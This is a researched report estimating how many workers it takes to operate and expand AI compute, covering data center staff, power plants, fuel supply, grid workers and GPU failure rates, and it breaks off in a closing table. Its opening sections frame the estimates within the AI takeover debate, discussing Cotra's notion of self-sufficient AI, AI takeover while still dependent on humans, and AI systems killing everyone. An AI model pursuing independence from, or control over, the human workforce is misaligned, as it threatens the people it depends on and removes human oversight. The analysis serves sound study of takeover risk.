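# Keeping AI Compute Running and Expanding It: How Many Workers Each Requires

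## Why running a fleet and expanding it need separate counts

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to produce and run AI models. It consists of specialised chips in large buildings called data centers, along with the networks, cooling equipment and power supplies that the chips need. Some people keep this equipment working. Many others make it: construction crews, electricians, the staff of chip factories, and the suppliers of those factories. The number of workers needed therefore depends on whether the goal is to keep the existing chips running, replace them as they wear out, or have more of them next year.

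The number of workers required matters to the debate on AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human society. An AI that would stop functioning without several million human workers has to keep them. How soon it would stop without them, from within a month to only after many years, depends on which jobs they do, and a single headcount doesn't show that.

### What an AI data center contains

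The main component is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at the same time. According to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, a GPU needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, so vendors often sell GPUs in complete server racks. Nvidia's standard rack, a metal cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack outside AI. Those figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

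Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site power plants (often gas turbines), or both, and diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails. Epoch AI notes that the plans for one of Anthropic's data centers include 238 of them.

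Visitors to a data center see little of the work that keeps it running. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) describes a remarkably uneventful place compared with an offshore wind farm or a coal mine, and says that excitement in a data center probably means something has gone wrong. But pumps, generators and chips eventually fail, and somebody has to repair or replace them.

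### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Its largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent leading training run at around 10^26 calculations and a chatbot's reply at roughly 10^14. By those figures, one training run takes about as much computation as a trillion replies.

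A count of workers should treat training as part of running the fleet, even though it produces a new model, because the same chips both train models and answer users' requests, and their owner decides how to divide them. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The division can even change within a day. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote, in a text that the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud has reposted, that all the machines in its service answer users' requests at busy hours and that it moves some of them to research and training at night.

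A fleet here means all the AI chips in operation, with the servers, networks, cooling and buildings they need. A fleet of any size can train models, even one that is shrinking, but training leaves fewer chips for inference in the meantime. Training adds to the work of builders and chipmakers only where a developer buys extra chips for it, and that purchase counts as growth.

### Why a fleet's size comes in gigawatts

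A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the average electricity use of Seattle. Power is a better guide to how much work there is for the people who install cables and look after chillers than the number of chips or H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chips keep getting faster, and a faster chip does not need proportionally more electricians. OpenAI's fleet grew a little over ninefold, from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose about 17 times. Each gigawatt therefore did nearly twice as much computation at the end of 2025 as two years earlier.

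A data center's power can be given as IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or as facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. For a data center with recent Nvidia hardware, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the GPUs by 1.53 to get that of whole servers, by a further 1.14 to include the remaining IT equipment, and by 1.4 to include cooling, lighting and losses, for a total of 2.44 times the GPU power. At peak load, about 0.41 GW of every gigawatt entering such a facility reaches the GPUs, and 0.29 GW goes to cooling, lighting and losses.

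The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle project, with an estimated 1.04 GW of IT power in November 2026. Epoch AI assumes that total facility power at Amazon's sites is 1.2 times IT power, which gives about 1.24 GW for New Carlisle. It expects about one in five of its estimates for single sites to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI also calculates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would draw about 30 GW of facility power if they all ran at full power at once, which is close to the peak demand of New York State.

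### AI that needs no workers, and AI that needs fewer

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, described the extreme case in her January 2026 essay *Self-sufficient AI*. She considers a set of AI systems together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. The set is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died.

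This takes both upkeep and growth. Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their hardware, which Cotra compares to a living body fighting entropy. They would also have to multiply. For a time, they could fit more copies on the same chips by making the models smaller or more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, more copies would require more mined quartz, wafers, chips, buildings and power sources.

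Ability is not enough to meet the definition. Companies might have AI systems that could run a power plant and still leave the job to people. If the people then died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy the robots they needed quickly enough. Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would cause their own collapse too. She grants that AI systems could take over and keep control before reaching it, while they still depended on people for physical tasks.

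Milestones short of full self-sufficiency may be more useful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the more sceptical Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree by decades about when AI might become fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests asking instead how many people a given population of AI systems still needs, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow the AI's directions. She argues that the difference between a million people and a thousand matters a great deal for judging the threat. She would like somebody to map the whole production stack and track the number over time, and she guesses that it is tens of millions today.

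Such a map needs a time horizon. In a later 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from "AI production", which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems. She calls machines adequate in a sector once they can produce anything there without people. Farming has not reached that point, even with tractors, because there would be no harvest without farmers. In AI production, the effect would depend on which workers were lost. If every chip factory lost its staff tonight, production of new chips would stop, but the installed chips would keep working, and the loss would show only over years as failed chips went unreplaced. If power plants and data centers lost their crews, the trouble would start much sooner. AI systems therefore depend on considerably fewer workers over a month than over decades.

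### Three scenarios and a formula

This report uses three scenarios to separate running a fleet from expanding it. In the run-down scenario, workers operate the fleet and repair it with spares on hand, but nobody makes new chips, so capacity shrinks. In the constant-fleet scenario, newly made equipment replaces whatever fails or wears out, so capacity stays level indefinitely. In the growing-fleet scenario, builders and chipmakers add capacity each year on top of replacement.

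Cotra's upkeep requirement matches the constant fleet, because it includes replacing equipment as well as repairing it. Her full definition matches the growing fleet. A run-down fleet meets neither standard, although it could keep a lot of AI running for some time.

The workforce in each scenario follows from one formula. It is bookkeeping devised for this comparison, not a result from the literature:

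**Workforce = oP + b(d + g)P + the larger of F and c(r + g)P**

- P is the capacity of the fleet in GW.
- o is the number of operating workers per GW.
- b is the number of person-years it takes to build the site and power supply for 1 GW.
- c is the number of person-years it takes to make the chips and servers for 1 GW.
- d and r are the shares of the buildings and of the chips that need replacing each year.
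- g is the yearly growth rate of the fleet.
- F is the supply-chain minimum, the smallest workforce that can keep every necessary step of chipmaking going, however few chips come out.

The total is the sum of the people who operate the fleet, the people who build sites and power supplies, and the people who make the hardware. The last group cannot fall below a minimum size.

A person-year is one person working full time for one year. The unit lets us add temporary construction jobs to permanent ones. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses it this way, with a figure of about 5 person-years per megawatt of new data center capacity, which could be five people working for a year or ten working for six months. In the formula, (d + g)P is the number of gigawatts that builders must complete each year. Multiplying it by b gives person-years per year, which is a number of full-time workers.

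The values of o, b and c must refer to the same kind of gigawatt as P. Applying a staffing figure per gigawatt of IT power to facility power would overstate the workforce by 20 to 40 percent, based on Epoch AI's ratios. The formula also treats labor as proportional to capacity, which is surely too simple for very small fleets.

In the run-down scenario, the last two terms are zero, leaving only oP, which falls as P falls. A constant fleet (g = 0) still needs bdP builders and the larger of crP chipmakers or F. The full expression gives the number of workers a growing fleet needs.

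F is the least familiar term. It exists because some steps in chipmaking need workers no matter how few chips are ordered. USCC notes that the Dutch firm ASML is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A world that wanted just a thousand such chips a year would still need people who could build and service those machines. Lee similarly points out that if a raw material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The size of F depends on which workers one counts. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, remarked that the chips and energy behind AI are very hard to separate from the rest of the economy. An estimate of F that counts only factory workers will be far lower than one that includes the miners and truck drivers, or the farmers who feed them.

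### The same sum for a bus fleet

A simpler example, with made-up numbers, is a town's bus fleet. The town needs 3 workers to drive and maintain each bus. Building a bus takes 2 person-years, and building depot space for it takes 1. Each year, 10 percent of the buses and 2 percent of the depot space wear out. The smallest workable bus industry employs 500 people, including those who supply its glass and tires, and the town cannot buy from anyone else.

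| Scenario | Workers for 100 buses | Workers for 10,000 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Run-down (first year) | 300 | 30,000 |
| Constant fleet | 802 | 32,200 |
| Growing by 20 percent a year | 822 | 38,200 |

With 100 buses, keeping the fleet level instead of letting it run down takes 502 more people, 500 of whom are the industry minimum. Growing the fleet then takes only 20 more, because the bus builders already had time to spare. With 10,000 buses, the minimum no longer matters, and growth adds more people than staying level does. The minimum stops mattering when c(r + g)P reaches F, at a fleet size of F / (c(r + g)). For the town, this is 2,500 buses if the fleet stays level and about 830 if it grows by 20 percent a year.

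The town could also use some of its buses to teach new drivers in the evening. It would carry fewer passengers then, but it wouldn't need more depots or buses. Training models on an AI fleet works the same way.

Real towns never have to cover the full minimum alone, because one manufacturer serves many of them. AI companies currently benefit in the same way, because TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, supplies Apple as well as Nvidia. A self-sufficient AI would have to cover all of F itself.

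Current employment is also a poor guide to how many workers a fleet of constant size would need, because the industry is growing so fast. OpenAI has tripled its power capacity each year, so g = 2. Ostrovsky reports that power requirements for data centers generally have roughly doubled every year, so g is about 1. At g = 1, if we assume that a fifth of all chips need replacing each year, five out of every six new chips would go to expansion and one to replacement. Counting everyone who now builds data centers or makes AI chips would therefore give several times the number of workers needed to keep AI running, unless the supply-chain minimum were so high that most of the chipmakers had to stay anyway.

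## Workers who keep a data center and its power supply running

In the workforce formula, o is the number of people it takes to keep each gigawatt of capacity running. Some work inside the data center. Others run the power plant, supply its fuel, and maintain the power lines between the plant and the data center. Job announcements for data centers usually don't count this second group because they work for other companies.

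### A day at a large site

When a server fails in one of the site's 72-GPU racks, software reports the fault and moves the server's work to other machines. A technician finds the rack, disconnects the power, network cables and coolant hoses, and replaces the faulty unit with a spare. The technician then checks for leaks and runs a test before the replacement goes into service. Technicians also install new equipment, trace connection faults and keep the halls clean, as Rumage describes in *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (2026), and they work in shifts that cover nights and holidays.

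Critical facilities engineers maintain the equipment that supports the computers. They monitor pressures and temperatures in the coolant loops, clean filters, test the fluid, and repair a pump while its backup runs. They also inspect the switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power through the building, and test the backup batteries. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state's legislature, notes that a data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that workers must replace as they break down.

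Engineers regularly start the diesel generators to make sure they will work in an outage, even though the backup is rarely needed. Most operators told JLARC they had seen zero to two minor power outages per site in the previous two years, nearly all lasting only a few hours.

Guards control who enters, and logistics staff receive shipments and order parts. Many of these posts need somebody at all hours. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a staffing forecast by the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, lists guards, facility engineers, mechanics, cooling technicians and control systems specialists among the round-the-clock roles. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40, so each round-the-clock post needs at least 4.2 people, or about five after allowing for leave and training.

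### Screen work and hands-on work

Engineers can do much of the work remotely, such as restarting a server, updating its software, changing the speed of a pump or shifting computing jobs away from a hot room. Physical tasks, such as changing a filter or tightening a leaking hose, have to be done on site.

Remote support also tends to shift manual work rather than eliminate it. Ascierto and colleagues assume that data centers under 5,000 square feet get most of their support remotely and have no staff on site around the clock. Someone still has to travel to the site when a part breaks. For larger sites, they assume staff are on site or on call at all hours. They forecast that controls and monitoring would account for about 165,000 of the sector's nearly 2.3 million full-time positions worldwide in 2025. That is about 7 percent, although people in other roles also do some of their work remotely.

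Operators can also postpone manual work by leaving a broken machine where it is and dealing with it later, perhaps along with many others, a practice called fail in place. This saves labor but reduces capacity somewhat in the meantime. Operators of a run-down fleet with few spares might do this most of the time.

Cotra asked whether the people an AI still needs would have to be experts. Much of the work inside a data center doesn't seem to require them. Ascierto and colleagues find that most jobs there don't require much formal education, and that experience or on-the-job training can usually take its place. Technicians typically need a high school diploma, according to Rumage, while critical facilities engineers need about three years of experience with electrical or cooling systems. The engineers would be harder to replace quickly. More than half of the operators surveyed in the Uptime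 Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) already have trouble finding qualified candidates.

### Data center workers per gigawatt

The energy news outlet Latitude Media reports that the most automated campuses need roughly 25 to 40 permanent operators per 100 megawatts, or 250 to 400 per gigawatt. It credits the range only to industry benchmarks and applies it inconsistently. For a planned site in Jay, Maine, it assigns 25 to 40 operators to the whole load of about 250 megawatts, which would need 63 to 100 at the benchmark rate.

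Figures from individual projects support the range better. Rumage reports that Google's Kansas City campus will have 200 permanent jobs for 500 megawatts, or 400 per gigawatt. Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at its Louisiana site, according to the business news site Quartz. The utility Entergy is building 2.3 gigawatts of gas plants for the site. If the campus uses all of that power, it will have around 220 workers per gigawatt.

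A staff of 250 seems able to look after the equipment in a one-gigawatt data center if it fails at a moderate rate and the site can tolerate some broken servers. By Epoch AI's ratio, about 0.71 GW of every gigawatt entering a typical facility reaches the computing equipment. At more than 100 kilowatts per rack, that is enough for at most about 7,000 racks and half a million GPUs. If all 250 people work in shifts, about 50 are on duty at any hour, or one for every 140 racks.

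Older data centers need far more people for the same power. Rumage estimates that an average facility of 2 to 5 megawatts has about 30 permanent workers, which is 6,000 to 15,000 per gigawatt. A small building needs an electrician and a guard much as a large one does, and it spreads each megawatt over many more machines. Ascierto and colleagues assumed that racks draw 6 to 8 kilowatts each in practice. At 7 kilowatts, the same 0.71 GW would feed about 100,000 racks instead of 7,000. Their worldwide forecast runs into the millions of workers in large part because of small company-owned sites. It also includes designers and builders, so dividing it by today's AI capacity would badly inflate o.

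Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, so it is the best place to check the benchmark against a whole industry. JLARC estimates that data centers there had over 8,000 full-time workers in fiscal year 2023, including contractors. Their power use was forecast to be about 5,050 megawatts in 2024, which gives an average of roughly 1,600 workers per gigawatt. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) lists similar totals reported by operators who claim the state's tax exemption, with 7,955 jobs in fiscal year 2024 and 9,395 in 2025, as new sites opened.

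This is four times the rate at Google's campus, and power density probably explains much of the difference. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers. At the state's average of 80 watts per square foot, such a building draws 20 megawatts, so it has 2,500 workers per gigawatt. If the same building were filled with AI racks and drew 100 megawatts, the same crew would amount to 500 workers per gigawatt. The crew would have to grow somewhat, since liquid cooling and denser wiring add work, but jobs such as security would not grow in proportion to power.

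### Direct staff, contractors and Oracle's thousand workers

Oracle's figures are much higher than the benchmark. Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at the company, writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that its AI sites typically have more than a thousand workers each as operations begin and grow. Oracle expects to hire nearly 8,000 people across four states, which would average about 1,600 for each of the five campuses Pitcock names.

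Job numbers for the same site can vary widely, as they do in Abilene, Texas. The site's principal developer, Lancium, promised 57 permanent jobs in return for a tax limit. Crusoe, another developer, plans to hire more than 100 full-time workers, including operators for the site's gas turbines. Oracle's claim of more than a thousand presumably applies there too, since Oracle describes Abilene as one of its own sites. Rumage reports estimates from 100 to 1,000 for the gigawatt site as a whole.

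Part of the gap comes from whether a count includes contractors. Direct jobs are on the payroll of the company making the claim, while contracted jobs may be just as permanent but are on the payroll of another firm, such as a security company or an electrical contractor. Contractors, including electricians, pipefitters and guards, make up about half of the full-time workers in a typical Virginia data center building. JLARC's economic model includes only the data centers' own employees, who averaged 4,400 in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. That is about 870 per gigawatt, compared with 1,600 when contractors are included. An announcement that mentions only direct jobs could therefore leave out half of the site's workers.

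In a colocation data center, the owner supplies the space, power and cooling, and the companies that rent the space send additional staff to maintain their own computers. A large AI site can be split similarly between a developer that runs the building and a cloud company that runs the servers. If each announces only its own staff, each figure is accurate but leaves out the other company's workers.

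Data centers also typically replace their computers about every five years, so a large campus may always have crews removing old racks and installing new ones. Pitcock's statement that jobs continue as operations grow and evolve suggests that Oracle includes some of this work. If a fleet were being run down and no new servers arrived, those crews would have little to do.

A company that wants a town's approval also has reason to announce a large number of jobs, while a developer who faces a penalty for missing a target will promise a small one. Pitcock does not break the jobs down by role or give the power of each campus. A one-gigawatt campus in Wisconsin, part of the same Stargate program as Abilene, is set to provide 1,000 long-term jobs, according to Rumage. A thousand jobs per gigawatt is therefore a plausible reading of Oracle's claim if it includes contractors and refits, but it would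 be a surprising number for keeping the existing machines running.

Measurements of actual employment after a site opens are rare. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Brookings, 2026), by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places that received a large data center with places where one was announced and then canceled. This comparison matters because counties that attract data centers were already growing faster than others. The paper finds roughly 100 to 200 additional local jobs in a typical county, depending on the type of facility. The estimates cover only particular industries, such as data processing and telecommunications, so they may miss guards and electricians employed by firms in other industries. They do suggest that a core staff in the low hundreds is realistic for a site.

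Based on staffing figures like these, a reasonable range for the data center alone is 250 to 1,600 workers per gigawatt. Doubling Google's 400 to allow for contractors, as in Virginia, gives a middle value of 800.

### Staff at the power plant

*Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies* (Jenson, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Department of Energy, gives staff numbers for typical plants, counting only people who work on site. A 600-megawatt gas plant has 25 workers, a 1,000-megawatt coal plant has 143, and a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant has 544. A 50-megawatt solar farm has the equivalent of 1.2 workers.

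Power plants rarely produce their full output all year, but an AI site needs power all the time. The table therefore divides the number of staff by average output. It also includes the workers who produce and transport the fuel, using figures from the same study.

| Source | On-site staff per GW of capacity | Average output as a share of capacity | On-site staff per average GW | Fuel workers per average GW | Total per average GW |
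|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 42 | 59% | 70 | 380 | 450 |
| Coal | 143 | 42% | 340 | 550 | 890 |
| Nuclear | 544 | 93% | 585 | 115 | 700 |
| Wind | 47 | 34% | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Solar | 24 | 23% | 105 | 0 | 105 |

Gas and coal plants have low average output partly because their owners turn them down when demand falls. A gas plant that served a data center day and night would run closer to full power and need fewer than 70 workers per gigawatt delivered, but it would need spare turbines to use during repairs, which would raise the number. By the same ratios, the gas plants that Entergy is building for Meta would need about 100 people on site, who will appear in Entergy's job figures, not Meta's.

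The solar figure of 105 workers per gigawatt needs more correction because it is based on average output, but a data center needs power around the clock. The site would need batteries for the night and extra panels for winter and cloudy weeks. Supplying one gigawatt through 16 hours of darkness would take 57 batteries of the kind in the study, which deliver 70 megawatts for four hours. Jenson and colleagues count zero workers for batteries only because they found no data on such jobs. With 50% more panels and a few workers for the batteries, 150 to 200 workers per gigawatt seems more realistic. Longer stretches of bad weather would require still more panels or a backup source.

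Nuclear power has the best staffing records. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Modelling employment in the American nuclear power sector* (2020), the 104 US reactors had 62,170 direct jobs in 2013, or about 600 each. This includes permanent contractors but not temporary refueling crews. The agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector* also gives about 600 for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Reactors at the same plant share staff. An older survey in World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* found 580 workers per gigawatt at two-reactor plants and 940 at single-reactor plants.

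Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, argues in *Manning Madness* that ten people per shift would be plenty to physically run a reactor, with perhaps 20 day workers in support. With five crews, that makes about 70 people per plant. Devanney points out that the 180-megawatt Yankee Rowe plant opened in 1960 with a total staff of 65. US regulators set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift, and much of the present staff exists to meet safety standards that an owner indifferent to accidents might drop. However, no large modern plant has run for long with a crew as small as Devanney proposes, so observed staffing levels are a safer basis for an estimate.

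### Fuel suppliers and the grid

Counting the workers who supply fuel changes how power sources rank by number of workers. A gas plant employs very few people, but more than five times as many extract and deliver its gas. Nuclear power has more workers at the plant than in fuel supply, because a reactor uses so little fuel.

Jenson and colleagues also give a much larger figure of 4.4 jobs per megawatt of gas power over a year, or 4,400 per gigawatt. It includes jobs in construction, at equipment makers, and at the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their wages. The figure is useful for judging a plant's effect on the economy, but the turbines could keep running without most of the people it counts, at least for a while.

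Grid workers are harder to divide among the customers they serve. *NAICS 22112*, from the data site Mewayz, gives an undated count of 374,178 workers in US electric transmission, control and distribution. That is plausible, since FRED's *Employment for Utilities* (2026) lists 601,400 jobs in 2025 across all utilities, including power plants, gas and water. Americans use roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 480 GW, so the grid employs around 780 people per gigawatt of average demand.

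A wider definition more than doubles this figure. The U.S. Department of Energy's *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026) reports that electric transmission and distribution gained 17,900 workers, or 2 percent, which implies a total of roughly 900,000. The department's survey includes contractors and builders, so some of those workers are expanding the grid and do not belong in o.

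Most grid workers do little for a data center. Mewayz's *NAICS 221121* counts only 19,570 people, or about 40 per gigawatt, in bulk transmission and control, the high-voltage system to which large sites connect. This is surely too low, because a utility that runs both transmission and distribution lines may be counted entirely under distribution. But the local lines to homes and shops clearly account for much of the labor, including storm repairs and tree trimming.

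A site that relies on the grid cannot secure its power just by hiring its share of workers, 780 per gigawatt. Supply and demand on the grid must match from second to second, so if most of the region's grid workers stopped work, the site's power supply would suffer even if few of them had ever worked on its own line. In the short run, the site depends on something closer to the whole regional workforce. Over time, the remaining operators could cut off most other customers and keep a few plants and lines running for the data center, but the site would then in effect have its own generation.

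Building a power plant next to the data center avoids the electric grid. A gigawatt of on-site gas turbines needs about 70 operators and a short connection, with no neighborhood lines to repair. The turbines still depend on gas pipelines, which are also a shared network. The Department of Energy's figures imply that about 250,000 people work in US gas transmission and distribution. On-site solar power with batteries avoids both networks but requires a lot of land and equipment.

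### How long each source lasts without deliveries

A gas plant is the first to stop. According to Jenson and colleagues' fuel figures, a one-gigawatt plant burns about 176 million cubic feet of gas a day, far too much to store on site in ordinary tanks. The gas already in the pipeline might last for hours. After that, the site would fall back on its diesel generators, which burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, or 6 million liters a day for one gigawatt. Operators size their diesel tanks for outages of a day or two.

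A coal plant can stockpile fuel outdoors. Generating one gigawatt takes about 15,700 short tons of coal a day, so a million-ton pile would last about nine weeks.

A reactor needs only about 22 metric tons of fuel a year for the same output and usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. A plant that had just refueled could go well over a year without a fuel delivery. It would still need its several hundred workers throughout that time, and then visiting crews to refuel it, who are not included in the employment figures.

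Solar panels need no deliveries. Jenson and colleagues assume that a solar farm lasts 35 years and a battery lasts 20. Inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, fail sooner, and a farm without spare parts would lose output gradually.

The other power sources need outside maintenance, which limits how long they can run even when fuel keeps arriving. The hot parts of a large gas turbine need replacing after roughly three years of continuous running, and few plants could make the replacements themselves. Transformers fail less often but are just as hard to make on site. A stock of spares would delay the problem for some years, but the supply chain would have to make new ones.

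Chips in a data center fail gradually, but a blocked coolant filter or a failed breaker can shut down a whole room. An unattended site would therefore probably lose cooling or power in places long before most of its chips wore out.

### Low, middle and high values for o

The low case is a highly automated site with its own solar panels and batteries. The middle case is a site with its own gas turbines, and the count includes contractors and the people who supply the gas. The high case uses Virginia's average staffing, a nuclear plant with a single reactor, and an average share of the US grid.

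| Workers per GW of facility power | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 250 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Power plant | 150 | 70 | 1,010 |
| Fuel supply | 0 | 380 | 115 |
| Grid | 0 | 0 | 780 |
| **Total (o), rounded** | **400** | **1,250** | **3,500** |

The low value uses a benchmark that may leave out contractors, and it assumes weather good enough for 150 solar workers to suffice. The high value fits older, less dense data centers better than new AI campuses. If the middle site drew its power from the grid instead of its own turbines, its share of grid workers would raise the total to about 2,000.

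Developers rarely state whether a site's advertised megawatts refer to IT power or facility power. If they mean IT power, the data center row is 20 to 40 percent too high. None of the three values applies to a fleet spread across small buildings, where data center staff alone could reach 6,000 to 15,000 per gigawatt.

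## How fast a fleet wears out without new chips

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. But some chips fail in their first month and others may still work after 15 years, so how long a fleet lasts without new chips depends on the share that fails each year.

### Worn out, written off or out of date

Companies spread the cost of a server over several years in their accounts, a practice called depreciation. Cost models often use that period as the server's lifespan, as Epoch AI's partly does. But the period is an accounting choice and doesn't measure when servers break.

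Chips also become obsolete while they still work. Fortune (2026) cites calculations that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, although the hardware could physically run a lot longer. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), attributes the decline to newer chips, which do more work per watt. A provider that is short of power can therefore earn several times as much by using the same power to run new chips. An AI with no competitors and no new chips to buy would gain nothing by switching off an old H100 that still worked, so its fleet would shrink only as chips physically failed.

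Heavily used AI GPUs can physically last more than three years, despite a popular claim that they can't. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces that claim to a pseudonymous investor's post that quoted an anonymous Google architect, probably from a paid interview. Goedecke notes that Google has reported eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilization, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Nvidia's finance chief likewise said that six-year-old GPUs still run at full utilization, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). These statements don't show how many chips of the same age have failed, or how many GPUs Amazon has replaced inside its old servers.

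### Which parts fail

An AI GPU has a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, mounted on a board with resistors and voltage regulators. The server also contains network cards and power supplies. Optical links carry data between racks, and pumps move the coolant.

Memory failures cause a large share of interruptions to training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions of a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. High-bandwidth memory accounted for 155 of them, faulty GPU computation for 50, network switches and cables for 36, storage drives for 30 and cooling for 2. The cooling count comes from a staffed site, where crews can service a pump before it stops, and studies of GPU clusters generally don't give separate failure rates for pumps or power supplies. The low count therefore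 isn't good evidence that pumps last longer than chips.

Network parts seem fairly durable. At the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and rack switches failed each month, and 0.051 percent of the switches crashed or had critical errors, according to figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Both rates are less than 1 percent a year. A breakdown of faults at ByteDance, reproduced in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), attributes 0.9 percent to optical cables and 38.9 percent to memory errors.

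Many of these faults leave the hardware usable. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and crash a program without damaging anything. Recent GPUs can also replace a bad row of memory with a spare one, up to 512 times. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which the same hardware can resume work from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites one set of 19 large jobs in which restarting on the same hardware cleared 22.7 percent of failures, and a smaller study in which restarts could clear 73 percent. Several more serious faults, such as a broken connection between GPUs, still require only a GPU reset or a server reboot, according to Lablup's list of error codes.

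### Failure counts from large clusters

The best-known figure comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU faults caused 148 and GPU memory caused 72. Tom's Hardware calculated a failure rate of about 9 percent a year by assuming that each of those 220 interruptions meant a GPU had failed. This probably overstates how many chips Meta lost, because many GPUs recover after a restart.

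The rate in Meta's newer job is lower. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 0.1 per GPU per year if each server holds eight GPUs. GPU memory and other GPU faults account for a third of these interruptions, so the comparable figure is about 3 percent a year, or 5 percent if every fault in the "PCIe device" category was also a GPU fault. Meta had by then fixed some common failure modes and become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs.

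Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Ten came with a GPU error code, a rate of 13 percent a year, but the true rate could easily be half or double that because there were so few events.

Error logs can overstate GPU wear far more. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs logged 63,253 errors, or about 32 per GPU per year. A single GPU produced 99 percent of the most common type of error. Only six GPUs had memory errors too large for the hardware to correct, and the staff likely replaced them. Those six amount to 0.3 percent of the GPUs per year, though this leaves out GPUs that failed for other reasons.

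*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) followed two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total for 11 months. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. Technicians also swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster, and the paper suggests that heavier workloads may be wearing them out faster. IBM's experience looks worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports hardware failure rates there of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing the vendor. If IBM counted servers with eight GPUs each, that would be 3 to 7.5 percent per GPU per year.

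The only detailed record of GPUs over most of a decade comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge from 2012 to 2019, and people interpret it very differently. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it to put the average GPU life at 2.8 years and the failure rate at 30 percent a year. Goedecke looks at the best-cooled third of the machine and finds that over 95 percent of the GPUs there survived at least three years.

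Titan had room for 18,688 GPUs, and its records cover a little over 30,000 in nearly seven years, according to *SSH-Net* (2026). That means at least 11,300 replacements, or about 9 percent a year. A rate of 30 percent a year would have required nearly 40,000 replacements, unless staff repaired and reused many boards. Even 9 percent may be high for a sound design, since *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) traces Titan's two main types of failure to bad resistors on the boards.

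| Cluster | GPUs | Period | Events counted | Events per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 54 days | 220 interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% |
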